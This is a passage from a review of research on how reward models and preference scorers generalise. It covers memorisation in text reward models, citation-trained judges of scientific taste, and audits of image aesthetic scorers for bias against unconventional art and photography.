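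A moderate drop in pairwise accuracy can come with a larger drop in how often the scorer picks the best of several replies. When tested on UltraFeedback, Llama students trained on that dataset in the basic way had a pairwise accuracy of 76.4% and picked the best of four replies 53.6% of the time. Students trained on HelpSteer3 scored 69.6% and 45.2% on the same two measures.

### What scorers memorise

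A scorer can fit its training pairs by learning rules that apply to other people's choices or by memorising particular choices. Only the rules help on a new dataset. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured how much scorers do of each.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked with 21 chatbots and scored the replies. In the English part of Community, about 770 people in India and the United States chose among four replies from a single model. From each dataset, the researchers drew 25 subsets, with each preference pair in 20 of them, and trained a reward model on each subset. When they left someone out of a subset, they left out all of that person's pairs, so the reward model could not learn the person's taste from their other choices.

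For each pair, they averaged the Bradley-Terry probability that the scorers gave to the person's actual choice:

memorisation = average over the 20 scorers that trained on the pair − average over the 5 that did not

Suppose someone preferred a one-line reply to a long one. If the 20 scorers trained on this pair give that choice a probability of 85% and the 5 that weren't give it 35%, memorisation is the difference, 0.50, and the 20 got the pair right only because they were trained on it. If the figures are 90% and 85%, memorisation is 0.05, so other people's choices were enough to predict this one.

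To find out which pairs needed memorising, they trained a small network to predict these averages from features of the replies and facts about the users. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which chatbot had written each reply. The scorers weren't given this information, so they must have inferred it from the writing. They ranked the 21 chatbots much as people did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. When someone preferred a reply from one of the less popular chatbots, the scorers did much worse on pairs they hadn't seen, but only moderately worse on pairs they had.

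A chatbot's house style is a reasonable clue to quality in PRISM, since better chatbots presumably write better replies. But it doesn't help in choosing between two replies from the same chatbot, and the scorers did worse on those pairs. This matters in practice because developers who pick the best of N candidates usually take all of them from one model.

In Community, the scorers did poorly at predicting the choices of people who had at most finished secondary school, and tended to get them right only after training on them. Nearly all these people came from a second wave of recruitment, added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the other participants in their English or the topics they discussed, and treat the effect as an artefact of how the dataset was built. But the effect could also reflect a real difference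 in taste, because a scorer trained mostly on other people would fail in the same way if less-educated users wanted different answers.

On unseen pairs, the scorers relied on simple preferences for longer, more complex and more compliant replies. They had to memorise cases in which someone preferred a shorter reply or a refusal. Those memorised cases don't help on a new dataset, where every pair is unseen, so only the simple preferences carry over. This could seriously reduce accuracy on the harmlessness datasets of Le and colleagues, where the preferred reply is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs.

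The scorers also memorised pairs where the user had a strong preference more than pairs where the preference was slight. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a waste of capacity, because clear cases should be the easiest to learn from general rules. In PRISM, though, the training loss included a term that favoured larger score gaps on those pairs, which caused part of the result. The same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss had no such term.

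These models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was only 63% in PRISM and 69% in Community. To study memorisation, they were trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy was best after one. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, including each pair in eight training subsets and leaving it out of two. The results for individual pairs correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same kinds of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and did not do much better on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to models above 10 billion parameters. With so few held-out runs per pair, the estimates for single pairs are also noisy.

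### Scorer failure or real disagreement

How much of a drop is the scorer's fault? Suppose a scorer matches its original annotators' taste on a share a of the new pairs, and those annotators would agree with the new ones on a share g. If the scorer's mistakes have nothing to do with where the two groups disagree, then

accuracy on the new labels = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

If a and g are both 0.8, this gives 68%, even if the scorer is as accurate on the new items as on the old ones. A scorer whose accuracy had dropped to 68% on the new items would get the same figure if the two groups agreed about everything.

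The existing results are mixed. Lin and colleagues note that the same labellers judged the Reddit and news summaries, so the result of Stiennon and colleagues has little to do with disagreement between groups. The larger scorer also did well in that study. The failure to transfer from Arena to HH-RLHF looks more like a conflict over refusals. The results for RAIL and PKU are harder to explain. A scorer trained on RAIL matches over 95% of PKU's labels, so the two sets of labels can't conflict much on PKU's pairs, yet PKU-trained scorers fall about 10 points short on RAIL. Either PKU's pairs don't cover something needed to judge RAIL's, or RAIL's criteria, which include more than safety, lead to different choices on RAIL's own pairs.

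Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained a scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all four scorers on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which an existing reward model had relabelled. The scorer trained on UltraFeedback was 82.2% accurate, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Since the test pairs, their labels and the amount of training data were the same, the gaps must come from what was in the training data.

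To explain these results, Pukdee and colleagues use a measure called connectivity. For any two scorers the model could represent, they divide how much the two differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio across all pairs of scorers. When it is close to zero, two scorers can look almost identical in training and still disagree in the test, like the earlier scorers that agree on essays but not on haiku. SHP had the highest connectivity to the UltraFeedback test, and HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had much less, which fits their lower accuracy. UltraFeedback itself had less than SHP but did better, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to larger gaps between its scores. With only four datasets, this evidence is suggestive at best.

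Their training labels still came from four different sources, so differences in taste between those sources could explain some of the gaps. Relabelling the training pairs with the same judge as the test pairs would remove those differences, and any remaining gap would be due to the items. This would take little work, but it would measure how well scorers learn a reward model's preferences, not a person's.

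The most direct way to tell whether a scorer of human taste has failed or the two groups of annotators disagree is to have both groups label the same pairs, drawn from both datasets. If a scorer trained on HelpSteer3 matched HelpSteer3's annotators on Anthropic's short replies but didn't match Anthropic's annotators, the problem would be disagreement between the groups. If it matched neither group, the scorer would have failed. Each group would need to label each pair several times, because otherwise individual annotators' inconsistency could look like disagreement between the groups. Some annotators should also work under the other dataset's instructions, since a difference in instructions can look like a difference in taste.

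Community already contains a few conversations in which different people responded to the same prompt, because in about 2% of cases its users started from one the researchers had written. Comparing the two recruitment waves on those conversations would show whether the second wave chose differently when given the same prompts. But 2% of the English conversations is only about 350, and the second wave made up around 13% of the users, so there may be fewer than 50 conversations from that wave.

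## Scientific taste tested on new years, fields and judges

In the transfer tests discussed so far, a new dataset usually meant new annotators too. In science, citations can replace annotators' labels because they show which papers researchers value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) used citations to train Scientific Judge, a generative reward model that compares two papers. Its best version was as accurate on papers from a later year as on papers from the training period, and it also predicted reviewers' ratings. These are the best results on new material of any scorer discussed so far.

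### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, a preprint server, by the end of 2024. They formed 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same subfield and roughly the same period, so that neither field nor age gives a paper an advantage. The preferred paper in each pair has at least 8 more citations than the other, which has at most 70% as many.

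The model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. In training, it makes eight attempts at each pair, and reinforcement learning makes the attempts that picked the more-cited paper more likely. The test presents each pair in both orders, and an answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 30-billion-parameter version, which started from the language model Qwen3-30B.

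| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Reviewers' ratings at ICLR | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Altmetric scores | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

ICLR is a machine-learning conference, and Altmetric scores measure online attention. On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without training on citation pairs, about one percentage point below the trained judge.

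The tests differ in difficulty, so the 88.5% on reviewer ratings doesn't show that the judge predicts reviewers better than citations. Tong and colleagues used only ICLR papers from the top and bottom 10% of ratings, and left out those on which reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. The median pair was 6.1 points apart on a 10-point scale. A judge could do well on such pairs and still be no help with borderline submissions. The 1,000 citation pairs differ by at least 32 citations, and are also clearer than the training pairs. The Altmetric pairs come from the same pool of papers, and papers that attract attention online probably attract citations too.

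Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge was picking up on well-known research groups or popular topics. They built 541 pairs of computer science papers in which both papers are linked to the same faculty member and date from the same quarter, and another 245 pairs from papers on very similar topics. Training still improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so differences in author, institution or broad topic can't explain most of the gain. Fashion is harder to rule out, because one method can be popular within a topic, and papers that use it also get cited more.

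### How the order rule affects the gains

A model that guesses at random each time picks the right paper in both orders 25% of the time, and a model that always picks the first paper scores zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after it. The starting score is so far below 25% that it suggests the model was choosing by position or failing to give a usable answer. Training can fix either problem without improving the model's taste.

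The same can happen in larger models. Suppose a model gives the same verdict in both orders for 70% of pairs, and 80% of those verdicts are right, so it scores 56%. If training makes it consistent on 95% of pairs and still only 80% of those verdicts are right, its score rises to 76%. Tong and colleagues' tables give only the combined score, so they don't show how much of a gain comes from better judgement. The final scores are easier to interpret, because a model that is right in both orders on 82.7% of pairs clearly predicts citations well.

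### From computer science to physics

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science papers alone. The table shows accuracy on physics, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields | Share of gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.8 | 60.6 | 74.1 | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 | 39% |
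| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.2 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 98% |

For Qwen3-30B, training only on computer science adds 6.5 points on physics, about two fifths of the 16.8 points added by training on all fields. The computer science judges had only about a tenth as many training pairs, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the smaller gain. On computer science, the 30B judge trained only on that field scored 82.7%, close to the 83.5% it reached when trained on all fields. The lack of physics pairs, which make up 83% of the full training set, seems to matter more.

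The 14B model judged physics papers almost as well without training on them. Adding nearly 600,000 physics pairs, along with those from the other fields, raised its physics score by only 0.6 points, or about two test pairs. Part of the reason may be that training removed its position bias. Its rise from 56% to 76% is the same as in the invented example above, and a model that learns on computer science papers to ignore the order of each pair will ignore it on physics papers too.

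Size may also matter, since the shortfall on physics shrinks from 6.7 points for the 7B version of Qwen2.5 to 0.3 for the 32B version. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so in that respect it is a small model. But the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept 84% of its gain, so size can't be the only reason, and Tong and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

### One year later

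The 30B judge's steady accuracy on 2025 papers also depends on its starting model. The judges built on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B carried over best to physics, but within a year their accuracy fell from 79.9% to 72.5% and from 81.5% to 73.9%, respectively. In computer science, the larger one's accuracy fell by 12 points.

The most likely reason is that these Qwen3 models came out in July and August 2025, while Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so only the Qwen3 models could have learned which topics were taking off by mid-2025. If so, a judge would need a recent language model underneath it to keep up, even when its citation training stays the same. The Qwen3 judges had not simply memorised the test papers, since the 30B version still got 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, after its starting model was released.

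The citation counts for this test date from July 2026, when the papers were roughly 7 to 19 months old. Such early counts may reflect current fashion more than lasting influence. *MIRAI* (2026), which predicts citations up to five years ahead, reports an overall decline in accuracy across test years. The decline comes from physics and mathematics, while accuracy on computer science is stable. *SciImpact* (2026) finds that citation prediction is about equally accurate for papers from each five-year period between 2001 and 2020, but it groups the test papers by age rather than training on one period and testing on another.

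### What an abstract leaves out

These tests change the year, the field and the measure of success, but the judge's input is always titles and abstracts that researchers wrote for other researchers. The style of writing changes much less than in RM-Bench or reWordBench. Other developers have used the judge on different material. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses the 30B version to compare model-written proposals with reconstructed grant proposals, and Tong and colleagues used a smaller version to train an idea generator.

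In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 600 ideas from published papers in several ways, such as adding grand claims, removing the substance or introducing a flaw in the logic. Language models then scored the versions. They gave the version with better substance a higher score only 50.4% of the time. When the weaker version also had a more persuasive style, the figure was 55.4%. Both tests count ties as failures, so a judge that gives many ideas the same score will do badly. The judges were poor at recognising substance even when the weaker version wasn't more persuasive, so persuasive writing doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

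Even a skilled judge can't get all the relevant information from the text. In a small test in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a language model chose between research ideas that scientists had carried out and untested rewrites of those ideas. It preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting it search the literature did not solve the problem.

### Taste learned from publication decisions

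In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on publication decisions rather than citations. They object that citations build up over years, depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks, and are unknown when an editor decides whether to publish. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and a fixed procedure turned each article into a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but no methods, results or names. The model had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

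The best trained model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, four trained models scored 55% to 59%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2%, and 11 leading general models averaged 31.1%.

Without training, the general models could often rank pitches correctly but misplaced the boundaries between journal tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro put only 38.8% of pitches in the right tier, but when comparing two pitches, it picked the one from the better journal 77.3% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4.1 improved from 76.0% to 84.3% with training. The untrained models were also lenient, and six of the 11 never put any pitch in the lowest tier.

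The editors seem to have had the same difficulty with the boundaries between tiers. Their agreement was close to chance on exact tiers but moderate on the order. They also judged without the methods and results that journal editors would have seen.

Training on thousands of labelled pitches could teach a model which topics or phrases go with which journals. Gong and colleagues argue that the trained models can't be relying on such surface cues, because untrained models would then do better than chance. This doesn't follow, because an untrained model hasn't learned those associations. Tests on changed material are more informative. This table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on management articles.

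| Change | Model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training articles from 2015–2020 | Qwen3-30B | 58.3 | 46.7 |
| Pitch cut to a short statement | GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 49.2 |
| Pitch cut to a short statement | GPT-4.1-nano | 57.5 | 33.3 |
| Seven other fields | GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 37.9 |
| Seven other fields | Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 32.4 |

GPT-4.1-nano was slightly better than GPT-4.1 on full pitches but 16 points worse on short ones. A developer who tested both only on full pitches would have picked the wrong model for short statements. The short versions leave out some content, so style doesn't explain the whole drop, but the missing content was the same for both models.

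The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues think standards had risen as journals received more submissions and accepted a smaller share. This would be a preference shift in how good a pitch must be to reach a given tier, and it need not change which of two pitches is better. Pairwise accuracy might therefore have dropped less, but the test used only tiers. The older training set was also a quarter smaller.

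Both this study and Scientific Judge trained Qwen3-4B, which allows a rough comparison. When trained separately on each of the seven fields other than management, the model averaged 58.1%, or 33.1 points above guessing. When trained only on management, it scored 7.4 points above guessing in those fields, or 22% of that margin. In the Scientific Judge study, the corresponding share from computer science to physics was 39%. One possible reason for the difference is that each field has its own journals and boundaries between tiers, while comparing citations requires no boundaries.

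### Experts judging proposals

Citations and journal tiers record what happened to finished papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which unexecuted research proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, all on AI safety, in response to questions such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

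Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement with labels from strongly confident researchers was 68%. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. Scores from other researchers match these labels 77% of the time.

The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and almost all the others scored within the range chance could produce. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but most models showed no such improvement.

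Some of the errors came from 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered it, although they and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right. If that figure and the 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about 23% of the 18 right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. In RMGAP, many scorers paid too little attention to the request, so models can make mistakes by giving it either too much weight or too little.

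The way the proposals were made probably added to the difficulty. Opus 4.6 wrote them and graded them over several rounds, and only the best went to the researchers. This would have removed many of the weaknesses that a language model can recognise, leaving differences that are harder for models to detect.

TASTE and the management study both find that general models given only instructions are poor substitutes for expert or editorial judgement. No model passed 60% on TASTE, whereas general models got 74% to 79% of management pairs right and GPT-5.4 Thinking got over 80% of citation pairs right, even under the stricter order rule. The management and citation tests use published papers that differ widely in success, while TASTE uses proposals from a single source that had already passed a round of selection.

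None of this contradicts the results for Scientific Judge, because Baig and colleagues tested only general models. Running Scientific Judge on the 92 pairs would test whether taste learned from citations also predicts experts' choices between proposals, although with so few pairs only a large difference would be detectable.

### One researcher's taste

Only some disagreements between experts come from mistakes. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A scorer trained on the average of many people's judgements can't reproduce these differences in weighting.

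Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 choices between proposals. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made these choices, plus 10 more for testing. The system rates every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, then combines the ratings using weights and conditional rules. The weights and rules start out the same for everyone, and come from the choices of three language models that were shown how the research had later turned out. The system then adjusts them to fit each researcher's 15 choices.

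Personalisation raised accuracy, weighted towards choices the researchers were more confident about, from 68.0% to 69.3%, or by about one of the 70 test choices. It helped more when the underlying language model was weaker. Accuracy then rose from 53.8% to 64.8% after 13 personalisation choices, but fell to 61.3% after the last two.

GPT-5.5 got only 47.9% with the 15 choices in its prompt. Some of that gap comes from the order rule, which this study also uses. The personalised system scores each proposal separately, so its verdict is the same in either order and it would get 50% by guessing. A language model that guessed afresh each time would get 25%.

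The average hides large differences between people. Two of the researchers judged the same 10 pairs and made opposite choices on five, so a shared ranking could match at most one of them on each of those five. After personalisation, the system predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of those five. Its total correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 out of 10 for one researcher but fell from 7 to 6 for the other, where it corrected two earlier errors but made three new ones.

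Fan and colleagues also repeated the personalisation starting from Scientific Judge. Accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 66.7% when they started from MLR-Judge, which rates proposals against a written list of criteria. The proposals were longer and more detailed than the abstracts Scientific Judge was trained on, and the researchers were not choosing by expected citations. Either difference could have lowered its accuracy.

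## Audits of image scorers on unfamiliar art and photography

An aesthetic scorer run on pictures from across the web will score museum objects, Cubist paintings and deliberately blurred photographs, whatever it was trained on. Researchers can audit how a finished scorer treats such material by running it on a large collection and recording which images get high and low scores. They can do this without the developer's help if they have access to the scorer.

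An audit can show who and what a scorer marks down, but usually not why, because two groups of images differ in many ways at once, any of which could be responsible. Taylor and colleagues quote Seaver's warning that audits cannot "explain conclusively how that disparate impact came about". So after auditing the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, they searched old code, datasets and a little-known video to find out how its creator had made it.

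### What the LAION predictor kept and dropped

LAION, a non-profit, used the predictor to filter a collection of 5.86 billion web images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5 out of 10, and about 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or higher. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on images that the predictor had selected.

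Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning women were more common above the 6.5 threshold than chance would predict, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. In the top set, 15,706 captions include "woman" or "women", 102 include "gay" or "gays", and 9 include "transgender". This doesn't show that the predictor responds to gender itself, because professional portraits may be more likely to have captions that mention women.

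They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints.

| Collection | Group | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Museum | Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
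| Museum | European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Museum | Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Museum | Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| WikiArt | Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| WikiArt | Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| WikiArt | Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| WikiArt | Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. The museum scores fit that conclusion, but also a simpler preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects, which Taylor and colleagues mention as a partial explanation. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Separating culture from medium would require comparing paintings with paintings and carvings with carvings.

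WikiArt avoids much of this problem because nearly everything in it is a picture. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or above, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. The predictor may favour recognisable scenes in a traditional style, rather than photorealism as Taylor and colleagues suggest. Impressionist paintings score as high as Realist ones, and the museum's photographs, with a median of 5.40, score lower than its European paintings. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, also found that the predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, and trained a replacement to use in their own work.

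### Where its ratings came from

The predictor learned from 428,632 rated images in three datasets. About 60% are photographs from AVA, a dataset collected from an English-language photography contest site active since 2002. Another 34% are early AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, 50 of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings. The last 6% are logos rated by 18 volunteers. AVA photographs average about 210 ratings each, but most images in the other two sets have only one. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the network and the mix of datasets largely by looking at the results and picking what he liked.

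These records suggest explanations that the scores alone don't. Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 under one theme isn't equivalent to a 6 under another. Photographs entered under themes such as fear got lower ratings. The predictor was trained on the ratings without the themes, so it could have learned to score frightening pictures lower, even though no voter had compared them with cheerful ones.

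AVA's creators had also found that photographs with widely varying ratings tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from each photograph's average rating, so a picture that half the voters loved and half hated had the same training score as one that everybody found mediocre.

Even with these records, the causes are only probable. Retraining the predictor without AVA would show how much the contest photographs influenced its scores. A low score for Cubism also doesn't prove that the predictor is wrong about its raters' taste, because nobody asked those photographers and enthusiasts to rate Cubist paintings, and they might have scored the paintings low too.

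### Changing one thing in a picture

Changing only one feature of an image can also help narrow down the cause. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in pictures of faces and scored each version. On AI-generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. The images it ranked highest out of four were darker by 26 degrees on a standard scale of skin tone, roughly one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use.

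On 210 real photographs, that shift was only 0.2 degrees, in the opposite direction. The original photograph usually scored near the top, and changing the skin in either direction lowered the score. Changing the lightness of the background instead had a similar effect. An audit that used only generated faces would have reported a large bias that was mostly absent on real photographs.

Blurring the photographs lowered the predictor's scores about six times as much as changing the skin tone did. This is probably useful for filtering out bad photographs, but the predictor takes no prompt as input, so it also gives lower scores to deliberate blur. PickScore, by contrast, gave higher scores to strongly blurred images.

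### Prompts that ask for an unconventional look

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested scorers that do see the prompt. For each of 300 ordinary picture captions, a language model wrote a second prompt asking for features that image raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. Image generators produced one picture from the caption and one from the second prompt, and the scorers rated both against the second prompt. A scorer was right if it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the second prompt better.

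In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture. HPSv3, an image reward model from 2025, scored the picture that matched the prompt at 0.17 and the ordinary one at 11.56.

| Scorer | Starting model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no preference training | 96.5 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | no preference training | 91.3 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85.1 | 0.713 |
| HPS | CLIP | 83.5 | 0.650 |
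| ImageReward | BLIP | 76.2 | 0.709 |
| MPS | CLIP | 70.6 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 56.5 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 38.1 | 0.385 |

BLIP and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text without any labels for which picture people liked, did better than every scorer built on them. If the prompts were too hard to understand, these older and smaller models should have failed as well. The information needed to choose the fitting picture was evidently available before preference training, which then either made the scorers worse at interpreting such prompts or added a bonus for polish that outweighed the match. Scoring the same two pictures under both prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the difference between the pictures' scores stayed the same, the scorer would not be using the prompt to choose between them.

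The accuracies overstate how well CLIP and BLIP use the prompt. Going by the paper's other statistics, the unconventional picture was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs, so a scorer that always chose it would get about 90% without using the prompt. AUROC, the last column, corrects for this. It measures how often a scorer favours the unconventional picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is right than in one where it is wrong, and guessing gives 0.5. CLIP and BLIP still rank highest and HPSv3 lowest, although the measure depends heavily on the small number of pairs in which the ordinary picture was right.

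The comparison is also less exact for HPSv3 than for the others. HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, a newer model that takes both images and text, and the test didn't include Qwen2-VL without preference training. PickScore and HPSv2 don't have an exact match either, since Xu lists them as using a larger version of CLIP than the one in the table.

A language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, decided which picture fitted each prompt, and Guo and colleagues dropped the ties. They compared its judgements with people's and got a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the labels are good but not perfect. Label errors don't explain HPSv3's low accuracy. If one label in ten were wrong at random, its true accuracy would be about 35%, slightly lower than the reported figure. But label errors could matter for small differences, such as the 1.6 points between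 PickScore and HPS.

Guo and colleagues also tested emotion by generating happy faces and editing them to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. Given a prompt describing the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%. HPSv2 did better than ImageReward on all three emotions, although its later version, HPSv2.1, had done much worse than ImageReward on the unconventional prompts. A scorer that does well on one kind of unusual request may therefore do poorly on another.

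### Real photographs and paintings

Generated pictures often look polished even when the prompt asks for something rough. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,928 photographs from AVA that use effects such as motion blur or grain. They treated the effects as deliberate because the photographers had published the pictures on a photography site. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. An image generator made a clean substitute from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the full caption.

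On average, HPSv3 scored the clean substitute 5.90 points higher, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the look of damaged or ageing film. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.90-point gap would mean a probability of over 99% that people prefer the substitute, but HPSv3 also estimates the uncertainty of each score, which brings the probability closer to 50%.

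This test compares real photographs with generated images, so part of the gap could come from a general preference for generated images. That is less likely because HPSv3's training data included about 58,000 high-quality real photographs. Comparing clean real photographs with generated versions of them would show how much of the gap remains without a request for an unusual style.

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset, using captions written by a language model. The paintings' average HPSv3 score was 5.86, which would put them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators, between Hunyuan at 8.19 and Stable Diffusion 3 at 5.31. Guo and colleagues place them just above Hunyuan, which doesn't match the published leaderboard. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

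The ranking is only a rough comparison because the generators were given different prompts, many unrelated to art. On the leaderboard's art prompts alone, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 5.98, which would move the paintings down to eleventh.

Guo and colleagues used BLIP to check that the paintings were not too hard to recognise. Its matching score was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. This shows that BLIP can connect the paintings to their captions, but not that HPSv3 can. Running the same shuffling test on HPSv3 would check that more directly.

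It's also unclear how many of the low scores are mistakes, since many people might prefer a glossy generated landscape to a randomly chosen abstract painting. LAPIS includes human ratings of its paintings, so researchers could check whether HPSv3 at least ranks those paintings in the same order people do.

### Training on agreement

To get consistent labels, HPSv3 required annotators to answer correctly on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, labelled by professional artists, before they worked on the main dataset. Between 9 and 19 annotators then compared each pair of images, and only pairs whose labels had at least 95% confidence were used for training. This confidence can be higher than the share of annotators who agreed. One pair with a vote of 8 to 1, or 89% agreement, had a confidence of 98%.

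Such a filter removes the pairs on which people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer a sharp portrait to a grainy one. A scorer trained on all their choices would learn a gap of about 0.4 points between the two. If the filter drops the pair, the scorer learns about grain only from the remaining pairs, which might be ones where the grain ruined the picture and nearly everybody chose the sharp version. A 95-to-5 split corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 points, and the scorer could then apply that penalty to grainy portraits that many people like.

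Guo and colleagues argue that unconventional taste is most likely to show up in these disagreements, and the finding about AVA's unconventional photographs supports this. But only about 652,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs passed the filter, although Guo and colleagues write as if all of them had. Another 250,000 came from an older dataset through an automatic filter, and the rest came from the datasets behind PickScore and ImageReward and from users of the image generator Midjourney. HPSv3 was therefore trained on some individual choices that other people might have disputed.

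PickScore and ImageReward may also have done better because of their labels. PickScore was trained on the choices of people who had written the prompts themselves, so someone who wanted a grainy picture could choose one. ImageReward's annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt before ranking the images. HPSv3's annotators were supposed to consider the match too, but were told not to judge by it alone.

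No experiment has yet isolated the effect of the filter or the guidelines, and HPSv3 also differs from the other two in its starting model. Ma, Shui and colleagues have already trained the HPSv3 design separately on PickScore's data and on ImageReward's data. Testing those versions on the unconventional prompts would show whether the data or the design matters more.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied facial attractiveness, a cue that people themselves bring into the labels. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

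The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, since these should be of similar technical quality. People tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked only about image quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Because they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

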